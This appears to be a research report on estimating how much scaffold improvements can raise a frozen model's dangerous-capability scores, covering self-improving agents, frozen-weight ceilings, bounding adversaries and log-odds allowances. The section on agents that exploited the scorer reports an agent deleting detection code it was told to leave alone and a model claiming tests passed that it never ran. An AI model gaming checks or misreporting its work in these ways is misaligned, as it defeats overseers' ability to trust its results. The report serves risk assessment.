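The scaffold that HGM found gained 27 points on the Polyglot search tasks and almost nothing on the unseen benchmarks. MGM's gained 42 points on the search tasks and 10 to 13 on the unseen benchmarks. An assessor estimating how a general improvement would affect a new task should use the gains on the unseen benchmarks. The gains on the search tasks matter too, because an attacker who can score the attempts can run the search on copies of the target.

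MGM's 10-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to six tasks, and its lead over HGM is three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs, so the variation between runs is uncertain. They mainly compare MGM with the original scaffold and HGM, so it is unclear how much of the gain was catching up with human-built scaffolds for the same model.

The SWE-bench search took 96 hours on eight H100 chips, or about 770 GPU-hours. That is nearly a hundred times the compute budget in Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment, but it would cost less than $3,500 at the price they used. The Polyglot search took 40 hours, which would cost under $1,500 at that price.

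Live-SWE-agent builds and changes its own tools while it works on a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, and does not use a separate search. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, this raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. The gain of 4.8 points is much smaller than the DGM's, but Live-SWE-agent started from a far higher score.

### Starting from strong scaffolds

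*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) began with some of the best human-written scaffolds. The system stores the code, scores and full execution records of every scaffold it has tried. These records include the prompts, tool calls and model outputs from each attempt. In each round, a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) searches the stored files for the causes of failure and writes new scaffolds. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

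The full records seem to matter a great deal. On a text classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0 per cent when the editor could read them, 34.6 per cent when it could read only code and scores, and 34.9 per cent when it could read code, scores and summaries written by a model. An assessor who repeats such a search with only partial records could therefore underestimate what the search can achieve.

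On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the search started from two human-built scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best scaffold it found scored 76.4 per cent, which is 18.4 points above Claude Code, 13.5 above Terminus 2 and 1.7 above Terminus-KIRA. ForgeCode, another human-built agent, has a higher reported score of 81.8 per cent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from ForgeCode's public code.

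The table divides each gain into the part below the best human-built score and the part above it. The scores for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the human-built agent it is compared with come from different sets of tasks, so that row is approximate.

| System and model | Start (%) | Best human-built (%) | End (%) | Catching up (points) | New (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
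| Self-Improving Coding Agent, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 17 | 53.6 | 53 | 36 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness, Claude Opus 4.6, TerminalBench-2 | 74.7 | 81.8 | 76.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness, Claude Haiku 4.5, TerminalBench-2 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Without ForgeCode, the best human-built scaffold for Opus 4.6 would score 75.3 per cent, and the agent-written scaffold would beat it by 1.1 points. Even the 2.1-point improvement over human-built scaffolds for Haiku is only about two tasks. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks because they considered the benchmark too small to split, so some of the gain could come from picking, out of many scaffolds, one that scored well by chance.

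Their mathematics experiment did use unseen problems. The system wrote software that finds solved examples for the model to read, and the researchers chose the best version using 250 practice problems. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, five models scored on average 4.7 points higher with this software than with no examples, and 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search. Most of the gain was therefore again available from a method built by people.

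### Moving a scaffold to another model

A scaffold is software, so researchers can run it with a different model. The table gives the results of doing so without any further search.

| Search | Model in the new test | Tasks | Original scaffold (%) | Found scaffold (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
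| DGM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| DGM with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| DGM with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |
| MGM with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| MGM with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |

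Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements generalise across models. Their SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains amount to about three exercises out of 225 and could be due to chance. The scaffold found with o3-mini may have fixed weaknesses that the Claude models did not have.

Models that the original scaffold had held back gained the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor in the bare DGM scaffold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than the lighter V4-Flash in the original MGM scaffold. When a newer or larger model fails to beat an older or smaller one, an assessor should suspect the scaffold before concluding that the model is weak.

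Transfer also makes the search cheaper and harder to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest developing scaffolds on small, inexpensive models and reusing them on stronger ones. Someone could do the same with a hacking scaffold, running the whole search on an open model and using only the finished version with a commercial one. The commercial model's provider would see none of the failed attempts.

Results depend on the model that edits the scaffold as well as the model that runs inside it. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one, which fits the argument that the frozen model limits how much its scaffold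 can add. But a different model can write the scaffold, as in the *Meta-Harness* experiments, where Opus 4.6 wrote scaffolds for much weaker models. An allowance for a model frozen today therefore has to cover scaffolds written by stronger models that come out before the next assessment.

### Agents that exploited the scorer

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to stop an agent from inventing tool results. When its record grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

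To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers' software added a hidden marker to the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the marker later appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using tools throughout.

One agent reached a perfect score after two self-edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The detector then had nothing to find, but the agent could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool results from the output. Both agents came from a run of 150 rounds that tested each agent on three tasks. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

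If an assessor runs such a search to estimate later gains, this kind of cheating inflates the estimate. The usual precautions are to keep the marking program where the agent cannot change it and to test the winning scaffold on tasks it has not seen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. For the TerminalBench-2 result, Lee and colleagues read the winning code and searched it for text specific to individual tasks. This check is easier on a scaffold than on retrained weights, because a rule written for one task is visible in the code.

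## Theoretical arguments about whether a margin can bound later gains

The experiments show how much particular agents gained over a few hours or weeks. An allowance also has to cover agents that nobody has built yet, so it would help to know whether frozen weights limit what any scaffold can add. They probably do in practice, but nobody has measured the limit, and it may be well above a capability threshold. Another approach is to ask whether the testers are at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. This works fairly well while the model stays on its developer's servers, but not once anyone can download it.

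### The frozen-weight ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turned their comparison of the craftsman and his workshop into a formal argument in a September 2026 preprint. They describe a self-improving agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which the agent can rewrite. The agent revises a piece of work in rounds, and each draft gets a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes.

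Write V₀ for the starting score and η₁, η₂ and so on for the expected gain in each round. The score cannot exceed 1, so the gains cannot add up to more than the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

If scores cannot exceed 1, an agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, however many rounds it runs. Its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, because an agent that kept gaining at least a fixed amount every round would pass any ceiling. If no draft can score above some lower ceiling B, the agent can gain at most B − 0.4 in total, and its gains must shrink for the same reason.

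To apply this to a frozen model, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of solutions an agent can reach, even though the weights stay the same.
- There is a best score, V*(W), that the agent cannot exceed with any scaffold the model can construct.

The agent therefore levels off at or below V*(W), the frozen-weight ceiling, and only a change to the model can raise that ceiling. The agent may still improve in sudden jumps before it levels off, because each new tool can open up solutions that were out of reach.

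The preprint gives short proofs and reports that their algebra was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean cannot check whether the two assumptions hold for real agents, and the preprint acknowledges that nobody has measured either one.

### How much protection a ceiling gives

If the ceiling and the assessment use the same scale, the ceiling limits the later gain:

G ≤ V*(W) − S

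The model is certain to stay below the threshold only if its ceiling, V*(W), is no higher than T. In the earlier example, an agent solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold was 60. With a ceiling of 55, no new scaffold could take that model past the threshold. With a ceiling of 85, the agent could cross the threshold and gain another 25 tasks before levelling off. The theorem also doesn't specify when gains will happen. An agent that gained one task a week for 45 weeks and then stopped would satisfy it, and would reach the threshold after 20 weeks.

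Testing cannot easily show that the ceiling is low, because a score reached with one scaffold shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

Gains on a test scored from 0 to 100 must eventually shrink, whether the scaffold is fixed or growing, because no score can exceed 100. Assuming a ceiling is therefore informative only if the ceiling is clearly below 100. A time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete, has no upper limit, so an agent that has levelled off at 95 per cent on one-hour tasks may still be getting better at tasks that take a day.

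Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their proof only works for bounded scores. They expect progress to slow on unbounded measures too, because agents overfit to fixed tests, the remaining errors get harder to fix, and agents learn to exploit the scoring. They do not prove this, and they concede that exploiting the scoring corrupts the measurement without limiting capability.

### Who writes the scaffold

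The second assumption covers only scaffolds that the model can construct, but people and stronger models can also write scaffolds for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 without a scaffold, and automatically built scaffolds added 0.275 on average. With the best of these scaffolds, it beat the larger, unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. The paper's title uses the term "strong-to-weak transfer" for this. A ceiling on the gains from scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini could write itself would not have bounded these gains.

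Frozen weights set no limit in principle if the scaffold can contain anything. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, can simulate a universal Turing machine when it has external memory it can read and write. A universal Turing machine can run any algorithm. The construction uses a fixed set of prompts as the machine's program and leaves the weights unchanged.

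This result establishes what is possible in principle, but someone still has to supply the algorithm. An attacker who could write a complete program for breaking into a network would hardly need the model. The practical ceiling therefore depends on who builds the scaffold and how much they spend, as well as on the weights. An assessor who relies on a ceiling should say which scaffold builders it applies to.

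Less extreme scaffolds can also take a model beyond what its size would otherwise allow. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* describes a scaffold in which a checker decides when the model should go back and try again. A model of the same size that tried to imitate this scaffold fell short of the scaffolded model. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that always deleted and regenerated a fixed amount of text, the imitator could match the scaffolded model. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the checker's decisions, which fits the finding that agents gain most on tasks where they get feedback on whether they have succeeded.

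The ceiling also does not apply if the agent can change the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. SEAL got worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulated, so retraining has limits too. But anyone who has the weights can attempt it, and an allowance based on frozen weights does not cover the result.

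### Several agents at once

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also prove that picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the same ceiling as the best single agent, but sooner. That ceiling is the highest quality any answer can reach, not a pass rate over many tasks. If one agent can solve only task A and another only task B, each has a pass rate of 50 per cent, but running both and keeping whatever works gives 100 per cent. The five scaffolds in the *ReCreate* experiment likewise solved more issues between them than the best one did alone. So the proof is no reason to leave combinations of scaffolds out of an allowance.

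Without a reliable check on the answers, someone running several agents has to use something like a majority vote. The vote succeeds on every task only if fewer than half of the agents fail each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents built on two models from one company, and on 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed. Hackers rarely need a vote, because they can see whether an attack worked.

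### Data on agents that revise their own work

The preprint includes two sets of data on whether agents level off. In one, mini-swe-agent, the minimal programming scaffold, had four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench tests. Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each made five runs per task under three kinds of feedback, which gives 1,650 runs in all. The score for each round was the share of tests passed. The table gives the average gain in the best score so far:

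| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The theorem predicts this pattern, but two features of the experiment could produce it without any ceiling. The average includes tasks the agent has already solved, which can only add zeros, and the remaining tasks are harder. The software also stopped each run once the agent had passed, so nobody knows what later rounds would have done.

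A rough calculation shows how much the first problem matters. In one feedback condition, 113 of Sonnet's 275 runs could still improve before the first revision, but only 49 could before the third. If those counts describe the same runs as the gains, the average gain among runs that could still improve fell 57 per cent, from about 0.38 to 0.16, while the published average fell 81 per cent.

A faulty scorer can also create a false ceiling. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scorer on solutions known to be correct, it rejected 23 of the original 50. They repaired it and replaced some of the tasks before collecting the results above.

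The other data come from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines changed per commit fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by programmers at the same company before AI tools arrived show the same pattern. The fitted decay factor, roughly the size of each commit relative to the previous one, was 0.77 with AI and 0.86 without it. People also tend to make the big changes first and then polish, so the decline can be explained without a limit on what the model can reach.

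Lines of code are a poor measure of capability. The preprint's hypothesis was that stronger models would keep more of what they wrote, but sessions with Claude Opus and the less capable Claude Sonnet both kept about 55% of it. Neither data set varies the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, so neither can show whether a better scaffold would have raised the level at which the agents stopped improving.

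### Searches that stopped finding improvements

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* comes closer to testing the ceiling. In its experiment, a frozen DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent five rounds rewriting the scaffold it used to play text-based games. The model reasoned at length while rewriting but not while playing, so extra thinking during play could not explain the gains. The last column gives the best score among the other models the paper lists, which ran in different scaffolds.

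| Game | Starting scaffold (%) | Rewritten scaffold (%) | Best listed score of another model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, following instructions in a grid | 42.0 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 40.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| Crafter, survival and toolmaking | 11.6 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| MiniHack, small dungeon tasks | 0.8 | 15.8 | 40.0 |
| NLE, the full dungeon game NetHack | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |

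Tailin Zhou concludes in the paper that the frozen model limits what scaffold changes can achieve. The NetHack result is consistent with that, but when a model makes almost no progress, the search also has almost no feedback to learn from. Zhou lists this lack of feedback as a separate limit, and rewarding smaller steps might improve the result.

The results also show that a score near zero is a poor guide to how high an agent can eventually score. The agent started near zero on both MiniHack and NetHack, but gained 15 points on one and almost nothing on the other. On one group of puzzles not used in the search, the score rose from 3 to 98 per cent.

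In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), the same DeepSeek model solved 70.8 per cent of 89 command-line tasks in a human-built scaffold. The best of the ten rewritten scaffolds in the search only matched that score, and the other nine scored between 64.0 and 69.7 per cent. According to the paper, stronger models leave little room for a better scaffold. Ten attempts are weak evidence of a limit when 26 tasks remain unsolved, but the result fits the small gains from other searches that began with strong scaffolds.

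*SIA* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Automatic edits mostly fix how the software reads answers, retries failures and calls tools, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model could not produce with any prompt. If that is right, an agent in a well-built scaffold has little left to gain from such edits. But the observation covers only the edits agents have made so far, and the scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* did better on some tasks by replacing the model's reasoning with written rules.

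### The scaffold ladder

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would test their hypothesis more directly, but they did not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search or retrieve code.
4. It can write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would face the same tasks and run every round, even after a success, which would remove both problems with the earlier data. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Coverage shows whether a scaffold lets the model solve new tasks or only solve the same tasks sooner.

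They predict that coverage will level off for each of the first three scaffolds, and that the plateau will be higher when new tools extend what the agent can do. The plateau itself could rise during a run only with the fourth. If coverage were the same for all four, these scaffolds would not expand what the model can reach, and auditing the model alone would be enough on such tasks. Coverage is the more useful of the two measurements because gains on a bounded score will shrink with each successive scaffold.

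Existing results offer partial evidence on whether a margin can bound later gains. In Glazunov and Brand's hacking tests, tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score far above what it achieved in the same number of tries without them, so the tools seem to have made new tasks possible. The same tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which supports the idea that the model limits what tools can add.

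*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the choice of scaffold made little overall difference in ordinary programming. It compared three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line, while the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in which attempts succeeded. Two of the models scored almost the same in all three scaffolds, but the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the scaffolds with special tools than in the other two. An agent with a command line can already run tests and search code, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model gains from being able to do those things at all. None of the three scaffolds is described as keeping tools from one round to the next.

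The scaffold made more difference to token use. Kimi K3, one of the three models, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with only the command line and 1.3 million with one of the other scaffolds. For an attacker with a fixed budget, this reduction is roughly like doubling the budget.

Comparing only the height of the plateaus could also hide differences in which tasks each scaffold covers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Two scaffolds that each cover 60 of 100 tasks might cover the same 60 or, between them, nearly all 100. The experiment should therefore record which tasks each scaffold covers. It would also be more useful for setting an allowance if it included scaffolds written by people and by stronger models, since the frozen-weight ceiling leaves those out.

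### Re-assessment triggers that follow training

The preprint concludes that auditors should watch the scaffold as well as the weights. It acknowledges that developers already test with good scaffolds, but objects to when they test, because most triggers for a new assessment are training events, such as a finished post-training run or a large rise in effective compute. A developer that allows for scaffold gains with a fixed buffer is therefore relying on that buffer to cover changes its triggers cannot detect.

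This is broadly right, with some errors of detail. The preprint attributes the fourfold and six-month triggers to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, but the company had already dropped them. It does credit OpenAI with a partial exception for new agentic systems. Regular reports and calendar limits also catch scaffold changes eventually, whatever caused them. A buffer can therefore work even if some changes go undetected, as long as it exceeds the gain that can build up between two assessments.

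That gain can come quickly. In Zhou's experiment the largest improvement usually came in the first of the five rounds, and other searches finished within hours or weeks. Shortening the interval between assessments from six months to three would do little against a search that takes hours. It would help more if assessors ran such a search themselves before recording the score.

Watching the scaffold is also difficult in practice. The preprint acknowledges that it has no clear test for when an agent's reach has grown. Writing a new test for a program looks like ordinary reasoning, but running it can amount to gaining a new tool. The preprint suggests Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, as a useful starting point because it stores the scaffold as a versioned list of tools and settings. But Inspect does not record whether the agent extended its own abilities during a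 task. The preprint's criterion would also raise false alarms, because a scaffold can keep growing while the gains from it shrink.

Developers could instead limit how far an agent may change itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that when an agent can modify itself, good results on a sample of tasks guarantee good results on new tasks from the same source only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything the agent could turn itself into. The paper suggests accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a complexity cap.

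The result concerns whether measured gains generalise. It does not limit capability, since an agent can be dangerous while staying within the complexity cap. It is still relevant to an assessor, because if a scaffold can grow without limit, its gain on practice tasks may be weak evidence of its gain on other tasks, and an attacker has no reason to observe the cap.

### Substituting an adversary at least as capable

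An assessor can also consider what the likely attackers could do instead of what the weights allow. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The developer replaces the people who might misuse the model with a bounding adversary, a test team at least as dangerous as they are. If that team cannot reach a dangerous result, the real attackers probably cannot either.

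The comparison then depends on labour and skill. Suppose the developer is worried about lone terrorists and hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse the model. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers and are probably more skilled. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it too. The argument is weaker against a state, which could employ more people and keep its methods secret.

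Redwood Research's post limits the argument to a fixed model in a fixed environment. Over a longer period, the contractors would have to match the whole research community at improving the methods, and no developer can assemble a team that could. The problem is worst for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can keep building on it for years.

The post gives two replies. First, the developer can forecast how much methods will improve and add that to the team's result. Forecasts so far range from 4-fold to 40-fold growth in gains a year. Second, the developer can repeat the tests as methods advance and treat conditions as fixed between tests, so that the forecast only has to be right until the next test.

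Repeated testing works only while the model's weights remain secure on the developer's servers. If a new scaffold takes a hosted model over the threshold, the developer can restrict or withdraw it. If the weights have been stolen or published, the next test will still reveal the problem, but the developer can do nothing about the copies. The allowance for a stolen or published model therefore has to cover all the gains anyone will make for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker. The frozen-weight ceiling would be valuable here if anyone could measure it, because a ceiling below the threshold would protect against new scaffolds indefinitely, though not against fine-tuning.

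Even for a hosted model, a skilled team of contractors may lack what a customer's agent has learned. Published methods are available to everyone, but a year's notes on attacking one kind of system may be private. The contractors can partly make up for this by letting their agents practise on similar targets, then testing them again with the notes and skills they have kept. Agents that always start with an empty memory are less capable than the adversary they are supposed to represent, however many of them there are.

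## Calculating an allowance from the measured gains

The calculation below turns the gains measured in the experiments into an allowance, which none of the frameworks or experiments described so far does. No published source proposes this calculation, and nobody has tested whether it predicts later gains. An assessor has to decide who might improve the agent, choose studies that resemble the case, convert their gains to a common scale, decide how cautious to be, and combine gains from different sources.

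### The actor and the comparable studies

In this example, a developer keeps a frozen model on its own servers. The model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer's security staff have set the threshold at 50. The next assessment is six months away. The developer is worried about a small group with a few thousand dollars and any publicly available tools.

Which gains to count depends on the group's situation. Wei and colleagues distinguish compute that attackers use beforehand to build a better agent from compute they use during the attack. A group that has copied the target program can use both. A group attacking a live server that locks them out after one failure can only prepare, so the allowance for that case should leave out gains from repeated tries.

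A usable study runs the same model before and after the improvement. Leaderboards rarely do this because newer models usually run in newer scaffolds, as *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The study's starting scaffold should also be about as good as the assessor's. The 30-point gain that Zhang and colleagues reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore applies only if the assessor's agent was as basic as their starting agent.

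A gain measured on GPT-4 in 2024 may be too small an allowance for a current model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* states that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often get more capability by using more compute at run time.

### One scale for all the gains

A scaffold that takes one model from 30 to 38 per cent will not necessarily add 8 points to a model that starts at 5 or at 90. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

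x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. At 50 per cent the log-odds are 0, and at 80 per cent they are +1.39. To apply a gain, the assessor adds it to the model's log-odds and converts the sum, x, back to a success rate, p, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The scale comes from item response theory, a statistical method for school tests that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success are the ability minus the difficulty. In raw scores, gains on easy tasks shrink as the score nears 100, so progress seems to move to harder tasks. The scale removes this distortion. Meng and colleagues reproduced most of this apparent shift in METR's data with a single rising ability.

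Borrowing a gain from another model assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to both models' log-odds. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It gives each model and each scaffold its own ability score and adds the two. On programming benchmarks, the sum helped to predict how a model would do in a scaffold it had not been paired with before.

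The method can't handle a scaffold that is missing from its data, and an allowance has to cover such scaffolds. Hacking results are also evidence against simply adding the same gain for a scaffold whichever model uses it, since Naptime's tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows.

### A worked example

The model in the example starts at −1.39 and the threshold is at 0, so it can gain 1.39 before it reaches the threshold.

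METR raised GPT-4's success rate from 30 to 38 per cent by improving the scaffold, a gain of 0.36 in log-odds (from −0.85 to −0.49). Adding the same gain to a success rate of 20 per cent (−1.39) gives −1.03, or about 26 per cent, so the model stays well below the threshold.

The DGM rewrote its own scaffold and went from 20 to 50 per cent, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. The same gain would take the model in the example to 50 per cent and leave no margin.

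The table shows the same calculation for other experiments. The last column gives the highest assessment score that the gain would not raise above 50 per cent.

| Experiment | Before and after (%) | Gain in log-odds | Where a 20% model ends (%) | Highest safe test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench, compared with the human-built OpenHands | 51 to 50 | None | 20 | 50 |
| Hippo's memory on WebArena, compared with longer attempts | Average of four models | 0.25 | 24 | 44 |
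| METR's improved scaffold, 2024 | 30 to 38 | 0.36 | 26 | 41 |
| SkillsBench, skills people wrote, cybersecurity | 30 to 48 | 0.81 | 36 | 31 |
| DGM on Polyglot | 14 to 31 | 0.98 | 40 | 27 |
| Wei and colleagues, ten tries instead of one | 58 to 81 | 1.10 | 43 | 25 |
| DGM on SWE-bench, compared with its bare starting agent | 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 50 | 20 |
| Palisade Research's improved hacking scaffold, GPT-4o | 51 to 93 | 2.55 | 76 | 7 |

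Whether the model passes depends on which study is used. The highest safe score ranges from 7 to 50 per cent, and the DGM's SWE-bench run alone gives both 20 and 50. If the developer tested its model in a strong scaffold, the Hippo, METR and SkillsBench rows are the best matches, and the model passes on each of them. If the developer used a bare agent, it should expect gains like those in the last two rows, where the model fails or has no margin.

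An assessor shouldn't use a gain from repeated tries that was measured on other models. The gain varies a great deal between models and tasks, and retries are easy to run, so it makes more sense to run them on the model under assessment and include them in its score.

### Typical or high values

METR's central estimate of the gain is 0.36, but if the errors in the two success rates are independent, the gain could be anything from zero to about 0.74. The high end would take the model to 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent at the central estimate.

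Published gains are also more likely to be too high when a method's designers measured them. For Gemini Flash models, ReasoningBank's gain was 0.34 in its designers' test but 0.03 in another team's. However, attackers may achieve larger gains than most experiments found, because those experiments lasted hours or weeks on small budgets and attackers may have more time and money.

A typical value seems reasonable for a model that the developer can withdraw. The high value is safer if someone could steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

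The model's score is also uncertain. A model that solves 20 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate of up to about 29 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The difference between 20 and 29 per cent is 0.49 in log-odds, which is larger than the gain METR measured. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve this difference, so a larger test may improve the assessment as much as a better estimate of later gains would.

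### Gains that stack and gains that overlap

An attacker can use a better scaffold, memory and downloaded skills together. If the three gains are independent, they add up on the log-odds scale:

0.36 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.42

The model passed on each of these gains separately, but the total takes it from 20 to 51 per cent, just past the threshold.

The true total is probably lower, because a lesson in memory and an instruction in a skill may fix the same mistake. If the assessor counts the largest gain in full and half of each of the others, the total is about 1.11, which takes the model to 43 per cent. Nothing in the experiments supports using a half rather than a quarter or three-quarters, but the verdict depends on which fraction the assessor chooses.

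There is little evidence on how much the gains overlap, and it is mixed. In the hacking experiment, advice from earlier failures added almost nothing to ten plain tries, while on HotpotQA two scaffolds did better together than their separate gains implied. When a model is close enough to the threshold for overlap to matter, the assessor should test the improvements together on that model, which takes one more set of runs and removes the need to guess the overlap.

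### Where the scale breaks down

Log-odds are undefined at 0 and 100 per cent, and unreliable close to either. A model that goes from 1 solved task in 100 to 2 gains 0.70, about twice METR's gain, from one extra task that it may have solved by luck. The gain from 50 to 51 is 0.04. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated task difficulty on a similar scale in *BRIDGE*, and dropped hacking tasks that no model had solved because the estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable.

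An assessor whose model scores zero can start from the highest success rate the result allows. With 0 out of 100, that is about 3 per cent, and a gain of 1.39 in log-odds would raise it to about 11 per cent. This avoids dividing by zero, but it gives little information if all the tasks were far too hard, so the assessor also needs some easier ones.

Even in the middle of the range, the effect of a gain on an average score depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the model has a 38 per cent chance on half the tasks and a 2 per cent chance on the rest, which averages 20 per cent. A gain of 1.39 on every task raises these chances to 71 and 8 per cent, so the average rises to 39 per cent, not the 50 per cent found by applying the gain directly to the average. Averages in the original study understate the gain on each task in the same way. The two errors partly cancel if both sets of tasks have a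 similar mix, so the assessor should check how similar the mixes are.

Guessing also distorts the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25 per cent. A score of 40 per cent therefore corresponds to knowing about 20 per cent of the answers, and the assessor should convert 20 per cent rather than 40.

The marking rule can change the size of a gain. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 benchmarks and marked the same attempts under different rules. If a task counts as solved only when the agent passes every check, the success rate can be near zero even though the agent passes many of the checks. One legal benchmark in the collection has about 60 checks per task. If the checks were independent, an agent that passed each one 97 per cent of the time would solve 16 per cent of such tasks, and an agent that passed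 each one 99 per cent of the time would solve 55 per cent. In log-odds, the gain is 1.12 on the checks and 1.84 on the tasks, so the assessor must use gains from studies that mark tasks the same way as the assessment.

### Why months and compute do not convert

Some frameworks state their margins or intervals in months or effective compute. Converting these to log-odds requires data that nobody has for dangerous tasks.

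For months, the nearest available figures come from Liu and colleagues. In their data, each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to tasks that take people about 2.26 times as long. The length of task that the best models can manage doubled about every six months, so six months added about 0.85 units of ability. But each task also has its own steepness, a, which determines how quickly success rises with ability:

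ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

Six months of progress would take the example model from 20 to 37 per cent if a is 1, and to 58 per cent if a is 2, so an assessor would need to know a for the dangerous tasks. The rate of 0.85 also comes from a succession of new models. Estimating a rate for frozen models would require the fixed-model comparison that Lifland and colleagues proposed.

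Effective compute raises the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a formula in which a benchmark score is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of a model's scale, with a slope, α, and a guessing floor specific to each benchmark. If scale means effective compute and the floor is zero, a K-fold increase adds α × ln K to the log-odds. A sixfold buffer then equals METR's gain of 0.36 if α is 0.2, and the DGM's gain of 1.39 if α is about 0.77. If α hasn't been measured, the same buffer could be ample or far too small.

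### Alternatives to a fixed margin

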